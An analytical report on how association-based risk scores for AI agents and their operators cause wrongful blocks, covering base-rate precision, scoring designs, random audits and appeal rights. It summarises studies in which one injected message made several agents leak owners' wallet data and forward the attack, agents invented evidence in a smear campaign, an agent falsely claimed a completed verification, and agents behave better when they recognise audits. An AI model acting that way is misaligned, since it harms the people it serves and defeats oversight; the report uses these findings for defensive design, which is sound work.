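In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) objected that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of numbers added to the model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and usually when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

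In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained models on numbers from a model told to love cats. With the smallest LoRA add-on, the new model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full retraining. But full retraining could also pass on the preference if it used far more data, and they found some weak transfer between different starting models.

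A registry therefore has good reason to record which models a developer used to train a new one. The record should prompt a test of the new model, which can inherit a lot or almost nothing depending on the training method. The record is not evidence about the honesty of an operator who rents the new model.

Some of the tools needed for a recall already exist. Microsoft's Entra service creates each agent's identity from a blueprint, and an administrator can cover every agent made from that blueprint by applying one rule to it.

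### Same operator, same orders

A shared operator is a much stronger link, because bad actors work in bulk. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. They confirmed that 157 (about 0.16%) were malicious and attributed 54.1% of those, about 85 skills, to a single actor who imitated well-known brands. Anyone who caught one of that actor's skills would have had good reason to check the rest immediately. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise concludes that 703 malicious skills from a public marketplace reflect a few large campaigns.

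Identifying the operator is difficult. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) notes that bad actors republish the same malicious skill under new author names. Technical traces can sometimes link these skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes several skills with different cover stories that delivered hidden code in the same way and used the same server address. That address is good evidence because it is part of the attack, unlike the address of a cloud host that thousands of honest operators rent.

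Correctly linking an agent to its operator may not show that the operator controlled it. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that about 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, belonged to 17,000 people, or about 88 each. But the site had exposed roughly 1.5 million access tokens, and anyone with a valid token could act as that agent. An agent's misconduct is strong evidence against its operator only if the operator still controlled it at the time.

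### Contact and contagion

Messages can carry harmful instructions from one agent to another. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted, traded and messaged one another. In one test, an attacker sent a single agent a message asking it to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one leaked data and forwarded the message. The message kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents hit their usage limits.

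*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how exposure to unsafe work changes an agent's behaviour. In the four test set-ups, agents took prohibited actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work in progress into an agent's history and told it to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked for the harmful action directly. But because the researchers inserted the record themselves, the test does not show that harm would spread from agent to agent unaided.

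Contact is also far from proof that an agent joined in. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It found roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board and about 700 agents in the attack. Even if all 700 had used the board, about 500 of its participants took no part.

These findings support pausing an agent that has received suspicious messages for long enough to read them and check the agent's memory. They don't support a lasting mark against the agent's operator, who may have known nothing about the messages. Microsoft Research recommends quarantine for suspected outbreaks, and Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a temporary, reversible hold on all of an organisation's agents. Such a hold implies no blame if it ends when the check is finished and doesn't affect the operator's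 score.

### One million agents

A payment service, host or developer usually has so many honest customers that sharing a provider with a harmful operator is weak evidence of misconduct. Even a much stronger link can produce mostly false positives when harmful agents are rare.

Suppose a registry covers 1,000,000 agents, 0.5% of them harmful, and flags any agent with a certain link to a known harmful one. This rule flags 60% of the harmful agents and 3% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 20.

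| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 29,850 | 965,150 | 995,000 |

Of the 32,850 agents the rule flags, 3,000 are harmful, so its precision is about 9%. It flags almost ten harmless agents for every harmful one, and misses another 2,000 harmful agents.

The result changes sharply with the base rate and with how common the link is among harmless agents. In each case below, the rule still flags 60% of the harmful agents:

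| Harmless agents with the link | Precision if 0.16% are harmful | Precision if 0.5% are harmful | Precision if 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 3% | 3% | 9% | 51% |
| 0.3% | 24% | 50% | 91% |

The lowest base rate is the share of skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. It is only a rough guide, because skills are not agents and the researchers may have missed some malicious ones. A link that 40% of harmless agents have, such as a popular supplier, is nearly useless at any of these base rates. A link that only 0.3% of harmless agents have could justify a prompt investigation, but at a base rate of 0.5%, about half the agents with that link would be harmless.

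Precision can be far lower for operators than for agents. Suppose each dishonest operator runs 88 agents, the Moltbook average, and each honest operator runs three. The 3,000 harmful agents flagged could belong to 34 operators, while the 29,850 harmless ones would belong to 9,950. About 9% of the flagged agents would be harmful, but only about 0.3% of the flagged operators would be dishonest. A registry that penalised operators but reported the precision for agents would greatly overstate its accuracy.

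### Which harms would return?

Uninformative links would probably cause more trouble for agents than they did for people. In Chicago, only about 2% of people with an arrest record had a link to an earlier homicide victim. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 widely used agents they examined depend on three model families, so most agents are probably within two hops of a harmful one. The harm to honest operators is an inference, and how many would suffer depends on how the score treats hubs.

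Smaller hubs may be more dangerous for their customers than the largest ones. A marketplace that refused every agent built on Claude would lose a lot of business, so it would probably notice the mistake. It would lose much less by refusing all 4,000 clients of the travel agency's supplier. Under additive scoring, however, customers of the largest hubs would get the worst scores.

Feedback loops are likely if monitoring follows the scores. This is an inference from the urn model and the policing simulations, whose results depend on where inspectors look, not on whether they inspect people or software. Liu and colleagues' study shows how the conditions for a loop can arise. They ran only the 4,287 skills that an initial scan had flagged, and classified the other 94,093 as likely benign. That was sensible, but a marketplace that trained its next scanner only on the confirmed cases would be training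 it mainly on attacks that the first scanner could already detect.

A platform can reduce this problem more easily than a police force can, because it can log every agent's actions and run the same automatic tests on all of them. The loop could return if staff investigated only high-scoring agents.

Framing an agent would be much easier than framing a person. An enemy could put an innocent man into Chicago's co-arrest network only by getting him arrested alongside someone else. A stranger can create a link to an agent by messaging, rating or paying it, as happened to the dusted wallets.

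In a Microsoft Research test of a smear campaign, an attacker manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. One agent that objected to the "witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, so a registry that counted accusations would have recorded dozens of accusers with no sign of a common source.

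If a registry counted ratings from suspicious accounts against an agent, an enemy could also damage an honest operator by arranging for such accounts to praise its agent. Xiong and colleagues found that 81% of the Ethereum agents with a valid registration and a listed service had ratings from reviewers flagged by the study's funding rule. Fake praise can help a dishonest operator as well, since Zhang and colleagues report that a single top rating lifts the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold. These findings show that manipulation is easy, but they don't measure how often attackers frame a rival.

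Small and new operators would probably bear more than their share of the mistakes. A large airline can run agents on its own servers and pay from its own accounts. The travel agency rents most of its servers and payment services, so it shares more links with strangers, and a newer agency would also have little history to offset those links. The evidence for this comes from settings other than AI agents, mainly Friedman and Resnick's model of newcomers and Cloudflare's measurements of shared internet addresses.

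### What is easier with software

An investigator can test an agent in ways that are impossible with a person. Liu and colleagues ran their 4,287 suspicious skills in isolated environments with fake passwords. They saw warning signs in 762, reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. Wu and colleagues kept an agent's tools, target and starting conditions the same and changed only whether it inherited unsafe work. Investigators couldn't run a similar test to see whether a man in CalGang's database would have behaved differently with other friends.

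Liu and colleagues gave each test run at most 60 seconds, so their tests could miss the hidden instructions Tran describes, which take effect later. The same software can also behave differently with another operator's instructions and memory, so even if the supplier's standard product passes a test, the reseller's copy might not.

Researchers can sometimes also examine a model's internal activity. Gorbett and colleagues' best trained detector ranked a shared error above a correct agreement about 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only around 65% of the time on new datasets. An operator who rents a closed model usually can't inspect it this way.

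Investigators can use logs to refute a suspicion or a false excuse. On Microsoft's platform, one agent reported that it had completed a verification, but the system logs did not support this. Similarly, complete message records could show that the travel agency's agent never communicated with the reseller's. But one agent's records may not be enough. In another Microsoft test, an attacker asked an agent to collect private information from a second agent. The first agent rewrote the request in its own words, so the second saw no sign of the attacker. Investigators would have needed both agents' records to trace the request back to the attacker.

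An operator can also replace a faulty agent, but *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that undoing damage becomes much harder when agents share memory. A new copy may read the same poisoned notes as the old one. Replacing the agent also doesn't help if the bad score is attached to the operator.

### Who pays for a wrongful block?

The operator loses sales, and its customers may lose bookings or deliveries. Losing a payment account could threaten the livelihood of a sole trader such as the florist, much as losing childcare benefit threatened Dutch families' finances. The owners of compromised agents may already have faced charges for the AI use the attack caused. In Microsoft's test, the single circulating message caused more than 100 calls to AI models, all billed to the people whose agents it had reached.

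A block can also affect much more than the agent. In November 2026, a developer's complaint went viral after Google suspended his account while he was trying to use its Antigravity tool. Sharma (2026) explains in *A Google account ban just went viral* that such a suspension can lock someone out of email, photos, files and every service they sign into with Google. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed its systems for detecting hijacked accounts. This was not a case of guilt by association, but an operator who keeps its agents, email and customer files under one account could lose them all because of a mistaken link.

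In the million-agent example, blocking every flagged agent would be worthwhile overall only if stopping a harmful agent prevented about ten times as much harm as blocking a harmless one caused. A marketplace may have little reason to weigh the two carefully, because blocking protects its remaining customers, while the operators it turns away bear most of the harm.

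## Can the scoring be designed to do less harm?

A payment service can reduce wrongful blocks by changing which links carry risk, how it checks for errors and how it responds to a high score. It can make most of these changes alone, but Reid and colleagues point out that some controls depend on shared infrastructure, such as standards for identifying agents. Nearly all the evidence for these designs comes from simulations, past data or other industries.

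### Links of control

The simplest change is to let risk pass only along links that show who controls an agent. The reseller's thefts would then count against his other agents and any business he owned, but not against the travel agency. The service could still record that both use the same supplier, so it could warn them about a security hole.

Evidence on a similar rule comes from American road haulage, where some firms with bad safety records register again under new names. Officials call them "chameleon carriers". In *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, looked for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an existing firm, and counted a match only if that firm had a motive to hide, such as a history of safety violations. This picked out 1,136 applicants in 2010. Of applicants with these features, 18% were involved in severe crashes, compared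 with 6% of other new applicants.

That threefold difference is useful, but more than four in five of the matched firms had no severe crash, and GAO did not establish how many were old firms in disguise. Its figures make a much stronger case for reviewing matched firms than for refusing them automatically, and GAO recommended using the matches to decide whom to investigate. The regulator began testing the method in 2013 and extended its vetting to freight companies in 2016. Chameleon carriers are still a problem, and the Miami Herald reports that a bill in Congress would require automated screening to block them when they apply.

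A rule based on control also misses offenders who hide their control, for example by registering agents in a cousin's name. A service may therefore want to keep weaker links as leads and weight each kind by its measured likelihood ratio. In the earlier examples, the ratio was about 190 for the shared bank account and 1.25 for the popular supplier, which is close enough to 1 to ignore.

### Distance, size and age

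A cap on hops keeps risk from spreading to distant parties. If evidence fades as quickly as in the earlier calculation, a two-hop cap would discard little evidence. But the travel agency and the supplier's other customers are only two hops from the reseller, so the cap doesn't help them unless the designer also corrects for hubs.

One correction is to score a developer on its rate of misconduct, and to pull that rate towards the average when there are few agents to judge by:

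adjusted rate = (flagged agents + k × average rate) ÷ (all agents + k)

The designer chooses k, which sets how much weight the average gets. Suppose the average rate is 2% and k is 50. The small developer with 1 flagged agent out of 5 scores 2 ÷ 55, or 3.6%. The large one with 20 out of 100 scores 21 ÷ 150, or 14%. The large developer now scores worse because there is more evidence against it, not because it has more customers. The count should include only agents that do real business, so that idle ones can't dilute the rate.

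A scoring system can also let links expire. Ramji and colleagues tested this on Anduin, their ranking of service providers based on payment records. With the last 30 days of payments, Anduin's first choice matched the new provider that a buyer paid next in 24.7% of cases, compared with 22.8% with 90 days and 12.9% with 15 days. A month of records was therefore enough for a good first choice, although Anduin ranked the full list slightly better with longer records. Nobody has shown that a month is also enough to detect fraud.

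If every link expires after a month, a banned fraudster can wait 31 days and come back with the same bank account. A service can avoid this by keeping links based on control for as long as the ban lasts and letting weaker links expire. The florist's link to the fraudster would then expire after the florist changed accountants, but the fraudster would stay linked to his own new company.

### Random audits

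A service that audits only high-scoring operators misses fraudsters with low scores, and it may also fail to notice that its scores are unfair. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk profile in its checks for wrongly paid grants. The profile gave higher scores to younger students, vocational students and students who lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background, which went unnoticed for more than ten years.

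After journalists exposed the pattern, the education minister told DUO to select students only by random sample, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students had won one in four of the court cases over their grants.

Random audits give every agent the same chance of selection, but they find few harmful ones. In the earlier example with a million agents, 1,000 random audits would find about 5 harmful agents, while 1,000 audits of flagged agents would find about 91. A registry can combine the two by auditing flagged agents at a higher rate and the rest at a lower one. Suppose it randomly audits 10% of the flagged agents and 1% of the rest, and finds 300 harmful agents in the first group and 20 in the second. About 2.5% of the audited agents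 are harmful, but this overstates the rate among all agents because flagged agents were more likely to be audited. Multiplying the 300 by 10 and the 20 by 100 corrects for this and gives an estimate of 5,000 harmful agents, or 0.5% of the million.

This weighting matters because extra audits alone don't remove the bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when scores determine which cases get audited, a simple estimate can stay wrong no matter how many audits there are. Like Ensign and colleagues' correction for extra patrols, the weighting requires a record of each party's chance of selection, and that chance can't be zero for anyone.

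Random audits need large samples when harm is rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. The chance that all 17 pass is 0.75 to the power of 17, or just under 1%. If only 0.5% of agents are harmful, a 99% chance of catching at least one requires 919 audits.

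An agent may also behave better when it recognises an audit. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises half of all audits, and breaks the rule 80% less often in those it recognises. The audits will then find violations in only 6% of tasks. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes choosing the audited tasks at random from the agent's real work. Before the work begins, the auditor publishes a cryptographic seal on the list of chosen tasks. The seal hides the list from the agent and reveals any later change by the auditor.

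There is still little evidence that random audits can safely supervise automated fraud decisions. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested the idea on public datasets, but with simulated audits. Its guarantee also depends on a limit on how fast error rates change, which someone has to set in advance and can't confirm from the data.

Audit results are most useful when the registry publishes them by type of link and size of operator. Suppose it flags 100 operators for sharing a bank account with a fraudster, and 60 of them are dishonest. It flags another 900 for sharing a supplier with one, and 9 of those are dishonest. The overall precision is 6.9%, but it is 60% for shared bank accounts and 1% for shared suppliers. If the registry stopped flagging operators for shared suppliers, it would spare 891 honest operators and miss 9 dishonest ones.

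Some unfairly treated groups won't match any category that the registry publishes. Holstege and colleagues built a tool that repeatedly splits people into groups with similar characteristics and looks for groups that a score treats unusually badly. It needs no data on ethnicity. In DUO's records, the worst-treated group had more vocational students and more students living near their parents. The profile used both as criteria, so the tool had partly rediscovered how the profile worked. The researchers needed national statistics to show the connection with migration background. A similar search of a registry might show that it mostly flags new operators with rented servers, but someone would still have to check whether those operators were more dishonest.

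### What a link should trigger

A registry could block an operator only on evidence of its own conduct, and let a link lead only to a check, a lower limit or a deposit. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes something similar for websites, which would limit how many requests an agent can make and block it only for malicious behaviour. The proposal is untested, and each website would set its own limits.

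Even a measure as mild-looking as a deposit can exclude people who don't have the money. Suppose the payment service asks each of the 50 operators with the florist's bank-account link for $2,000, which covers what a fraudster would steal. Eight of them are fraudsters, so the deposits prevent $16,000 in losses. If all 42 honest operators can pay, tying up the money costs them $100 each, or $4,200 in all. But an honest operator who can't raise $2,000 loses the service, at a cost of $5,000. If this happens to just three of them, the deposits do more harm than the fraud they prevent.

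A lower limit on unsettled payments avoids that problem because nobody would need cash in advance. If the service capped each of the 50 operators at $200, the eight fraudsters could hold at most $1,600 of other people's money at any one time. The florist, though, might have to turn away orders in the week before Mother's Day.

Limits on actions also work when the agent is hard to identify. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for senior managers, recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the person the agent acts for before any serious action, a receipt, and a way to undo the action. These measures protect a customer whose agent has been hijacked. Confirmation does less to stop an operator who is the thief, because he will approve the action.

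### Limiting losses instead of judging character

AgentValve, the payment system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much buyers could lose to a dishonest provider without trying to decide which providers are honest. Suppose the travel agency's agent trusts a hotel-search agent, which in turn trusts a small guesthouse. To pay the guesthouse $50, the agency's agent needs at least $50 of unused trust on both links, and the system reserves that amount until the agency reports back. If the agency is satisfied, the system releases the trust and creates a new direct link to the guesthouse worth $50. If it complains, both links permanently lose $50. If it doesn't report back, the system releases the trust and creates no new link.

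The hotel-search agent loses some standing because of the guesthouse's conduct. That is a penalty by association, but it is no larger than the payment and falls only on a party that had trusted the guesthouse.

Short routes make AgentValve safer but exclude many honest strangers. A malicious buyer can build up trust by paying honest providers, then use false complaints to destroy trust between other agents. Each dollar paid could destroy up to nine dollars of trust if routes can have ten links, but at most one dollar if they are limited to two. But when Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments on a network built from real Ethereum transactions, a limit of one route with two links allowed only 13. Allowing up to eight routes with ten links each raised that to 50. Another 44 were impossible whatever the limits, because the network didn't contain enough trust. In a larger, denser simulated network,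 all the payments went through with eight routes of up to eight links.

The protection also covers only what buyers could lose at a given moment. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the provider can steal the same amount from someone else. Fees are another obstacle, at least on Ethereum, where authorising a common payment costs 4 to 21 cents. Ramji and colleagues found that the median payment in the largest agent payment system is 1 cent. AgentValve is a working prototype, but its tests used simulated attackers.

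Anduin has a similar limit on what fake identities can achieve, and applies it to rankings. Suppose the travel agency's agent has paid a map service $4. One other customer has paid $8 to the map service and $8 to a weather service, and another has paid $1 to each. Under the max-flow rule, the weather service scores $4, because any flow from the agency to it has to pass through the agency's $4 payment.

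A cheat who doesn't control the map service would have to send it at least $4 of real money, which it would keep, to raise a fake weather service's score by $4. A stranger also can't lower a provider's score by sending it money, so the attack that got the dusted wallets blocked would not work here.

Max-flow has another useful property, which is that it counts shared evidence only once. Ramji and colleagues compared it with two looser versions. One gives each fellow customer a separate copy of the agency's $4, so the weather service scores $5. The other pools the copies, so it scores $8. The table also gives the simple count of shared customers for comparison:

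| Rule | First choice was correct | Cost of putting a fake provider first for all 813 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Count shared customers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Separate copies | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Pooled copies | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Strict max-flow did badly because it gave tied scores to several providers for 78% of buyers. Two customers who independently choose the same provider are better evidence than one, and the strict rule discards much of that extra evidence. Designers of a suspicion score would face the same choice. If they let each incident raise a party's score only once, a single arrest could not count twice against the florist through his shared bank account and shared address. But they would also need a way to tell when two frauds are separate incidents, so that both count.

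The $8,259 is about 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, which makes a general attack expensive. Attacking one rich target is much cheaper. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and a cheat could reach first place in that buyer's ranking for $291. The rankings used only 24.4 million of the dataset's 66 million payments, all from a 90-day period, and the 813 buyers were fewer than 1% of those active in that period. The attacks were simulated here too. New buyers get no ranking, and a new provider stays unrated until a customer with a suitable payment history tries it.

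*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task. In its example, one agent has fixed bugs in 500 programs with a 92% success rate. Another has fixed only 50 but has also done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, confirmed by expert reviewers. For a security audit of software that handles $10 million, a single overall score would probably favour the first agent, while separate records favour the second. The first could also be asked for a larger deposit.

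Separate records for each kind of work would keep a booking agent's mistakes with fares from counting against its work on invoices. Separation makes less sense for dishonesty, since someone who steals through ticket sales would probably also steal through hotel bookings. Each record would also contain less data. With only 30 audits, the second agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. AgentReputation presents a concept but does not report an experiment.

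Publishing any of these rules helps offenders adapt to them. If a registry announces that it ignores links older than a month, they will wait a month, and if it counts only majority owners, they will buy 49%. But secrecy hurts honest operators, who can't avoid or dispute links they don't know about. A registry could reasonably publish which links count and for how long, but keep its fraud-detection thresholds private. Some defences don't need secrecy. Anduin's formula is public, and cheats still have to pay real money to beat it. A registry can also disclose that its audits are random, because operators still can't predict when the next one will come.

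### Identity without exposing links

Many weak links are used in scoring because it isn't known who runs an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving each agent a verifiable identifier, along with credentials that expire, cover only certain tasks and can't be transferred to another agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how investigators could use signed actions to trace an unauthorised purchase through a chain of keys to the company and person responsible. With this kind of record, a payment service could see that the travel agency and the reseller are separate operators even though they share a supplier.

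*AI Identity* (2026) describes a partial defence against thieves who take over an agent. Access tokens would work only with a private key held by the legitimate agent, so a thief would have to steal both the token and the key.

Identity checks can reveal operators' identities to everyone they deal with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state system that tries to avoid this. One government agency holds operators' verified identities and another records which agents belong to each pseudonym, so neither can tell on its own who runs an agent. Shops and platforms see neither set of records, and a legal authority has to obtain both to identify an operator.

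Businesses therefore can't use the system to look up an operator's other agents. This protects honest operators from guilt by association, but it also makes it harder for a shop to notice that 88 agents belong to one fraudster. The privacy protection is weak against the state, as He and colleagues admit, because a government that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. A fraudster can also get someone else to register his agents. The paper came out before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and contains no measurements of its use.

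Verified identity also excludes operators who can't get it, such as an honest florist who lacks documents that the issuer accepts. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, objects similarly to systems that check a user's device, because access to the web could come to depend on owning expensive hardware from a few companies.

Anonymous credentials may work better for everyday website access. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) warns that when one user of an agent platform attacks a website, blocking the source can also block the platform's honest users. With an anonymous credential, each user carries a cryptographic allowance. The website can check that some allowance is left without learning who the user is or connecting one visit with another. In one version, the website can deduct more for suspicious requests, and it can refuse to renew the credential after an attack. The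 reseller's abuse would use up his own allowance, not the travel agency's, even though their requests come from the same servers.

Cloudflare built a demonstration and measured the computing time, but did not test the method against real abuse. Issuing one credential for 1,000 requests took the server 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens. Checking each request took longer, though, so the total for 1,000 requests was about 0.74 seconds, nearly five times the total for single-use tokens but still manageable for many sites.

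Anonymity makes some kinds of enforcement impossible. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, April 2026 draft) describes a system that lets websites limit agents without tying requests to a particular sender, but acknowledges that the system supports neither lists of banned agents nor audits of an agent's behaviour. A limit on requests also does little against a reseller who needs only one request to buy a ticket with a stolen card. Payment services will still need to know more about their customers than news sites do.

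Guilt by association could also return through the organisations that issue credentials. Mozilla's design, PACT, would let many organisations, including companies that run agents, vouch for users. A website would learn that one of the organisations it trusts had vouched for a visitor, but not which one, so it couldn't give newcomers from a careful organisation a larger starting allowance than those from a careless one. To identify the careless ones, Mozilla suggests calculating how much abuse comes from each organisation's users as a group. If the travel agency's supplier vouched for all its customers, and websites stopped trusting the supplier because of the reseller, the agency would again lose access because of someone it had never met. Mozilla has not yet settled many of PACT's details.

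## What notice, appeal and removal rights would operators need?

The florist trades under his own name, so European law treats much of the data about his business as his personal data. If the travel agency is a company, it has fewer rights against the same score, even if a mistake would cost it more.

### Europe's rules for scores

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Companies can make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

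The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. The court rejected the argument, previously made by scoring companies, that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them because a bank or shop made the final decision. A registry whose scores payment services routinely followed would therefore probably owe the florist these rights directly.

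In 2025, the court decided what explanation a person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula was not sufficient. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For the florist, that could mean one sentence saying that his score would have been normal without the shared bank account. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

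A company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee genuinely review each case, though that would still be an improvement for the florist. The larger gap is that the GDPR protects only natural persons (human beings).

The EU's AI Act has the same limit. Its ban on social scoring covers rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. Fraud links and payment limits are related contexts. Cutting the florist off entirely because of his accountant's other client might be disproportionate, but no court has decided a case like his.

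### Europe's rules for platforms

Companies have rights under the Digital Services Act. A service that hosts users' content, such as an app store or a marketplace for agents, must give reasons when it suspends an account for suspected illegal content or a breach of its terms. It must state the facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Larger platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and cannot leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

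These duties depend on a complaint about something the user posted or supplied. A platform that closed an account only because of its link to another could argue that the duties don't apply, since it had found nothing wrong with the user's own content.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation fits the travel agency better. It requires marketplaces to give a business specific reasons for a suspension, and normally 30 days' notice before ending its account. But it excludes online payment services, where the agency's trouble began. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation but keeping its rules on suspensions and complaints for some years, because other EU laws refer to them. Anyone who plans to rely on the regulation would need to check whether it is still in force.

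### American rights

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives American consumers much of what an operator would want. If a lender turns someone down because of a credit report, it must say so and name the agency that supplied the report. The consumer can get a free copy and dispute an entry, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must delete anything it can't verify. The consumer can then have the agency notify anyone who received the report in the previous six months, and any employer who received it in the previous two years.

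The Act protects individuals, and mostly covers decisions about personal credit, insurance and jobs. A business that loses its payment service can usually rely only on its contract, which often lets the provider close the account at any time. When a bank stops processing a business's card payments for certain reasons, such as fraud, it adds the business and its main owners to Mastercard's MATCH list, where they normally stay for five years. Other banks check the list before they accept a new customer. A business that thinks its entry is wrong has to convince the bank that added it.

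### A reviewer for the terrorist sanctions list

The United Nations has a better-developed system for reviewing a list based on association, though the people on it are suspected terrorists. The UN Security Council can list anyone "associated with" Al-Qaida or ISIL (Islamic State). It defines association by acts such as financing, recruiting for or otherwise supporting these groups, and it can also list companies that listed people own or control. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026) shows that the list was still in use in August. People on the list face an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo.

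For years, people on the UN Security Council's sanctions list had no independent body to ask for removal. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was listed in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets without telling him the evidence. He sued, and in 2008 the Court of Justice struck down the freeze as it applied to him, because he had no chance to defend himself and no effective review by a court. European governments could not then obey both the Security Council and their own court. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal.

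After receiving a petition, the Ombudsperson spends about four months asking governments for information, then about two months putting the case to the petitioner, hearing the answers and writing a report. Either stage can be extended. The test is whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, so someone who did support Al-Qaida in 2001 can get off the list by showing that he has cut his ties.

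The report ends in a recommendation. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the petitioner's name comes off the list unless every member of the Security Council's sanctions committee agrees to keep it, or one member refers the case to the Security Council itself. A single government therefore can't veto a removal in the committee.

Kadi got off the UN list this way in 2012. The following year, the Court of Justice ruled that at least one of the reasons given for a listing had to be detailed, backed by evidence and sufficient to justify it.

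In the latest published count (United Nations, 2024), 102 cases had gone through the whole process. Petitioners won 71 of them, which took 66 people and 28 organisations off the list. A reviewer who looks at each petitioner's own conduct, and asks whether the evidence still holds, can therefore reach a different answer from the list in most of the cases brought. The 70% success rate can't be read as the share of all listings that were mistakes, because people with hopeless cases may not have petitioned, and some of the winners had probably been listed correctly and then changed.

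The process has serious limits, starting with the fact that it covers only this one list. The Ombudsperson depends on governments to share secret evidence, and the petitioner may never see it. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post, left in 2021 after complaining that the office lacked independence. The process is also slow and handles few cases. An earlier count from the same year was only two lower, at 100 completed cases (United Nations, 2024). A florist who waited nine months for a decision would probably be out of business by then.

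### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the U.S. government put a security label on Anthropic, a large AI developer, and two courts disagreed about whether the government had given the company a fair chance to respond. The label was based on Anthropic's own conduct rather than its associations, but the government applied guilt by association when it tried to extend the penalty to companies that dealt with Anthropic.

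The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and that no business working with the military could have "any commercial activity" with it. Both made their announcements on social media, and a formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March.

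The Pentagon relied on two laws, each of which was litigated in a different court. One covers only the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company due process.

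Lin's reasoning about notice would apply to many association scores. The designation rested on a four-page memo, and the main risk it described was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic learned of the memo only through its lawsuit. It then submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the military has deployed it, which the government did not dispute. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked first, and she saw no emergency that justified not asking. On the day the letter arrived, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic's chief executive about a contract they were still discussing.

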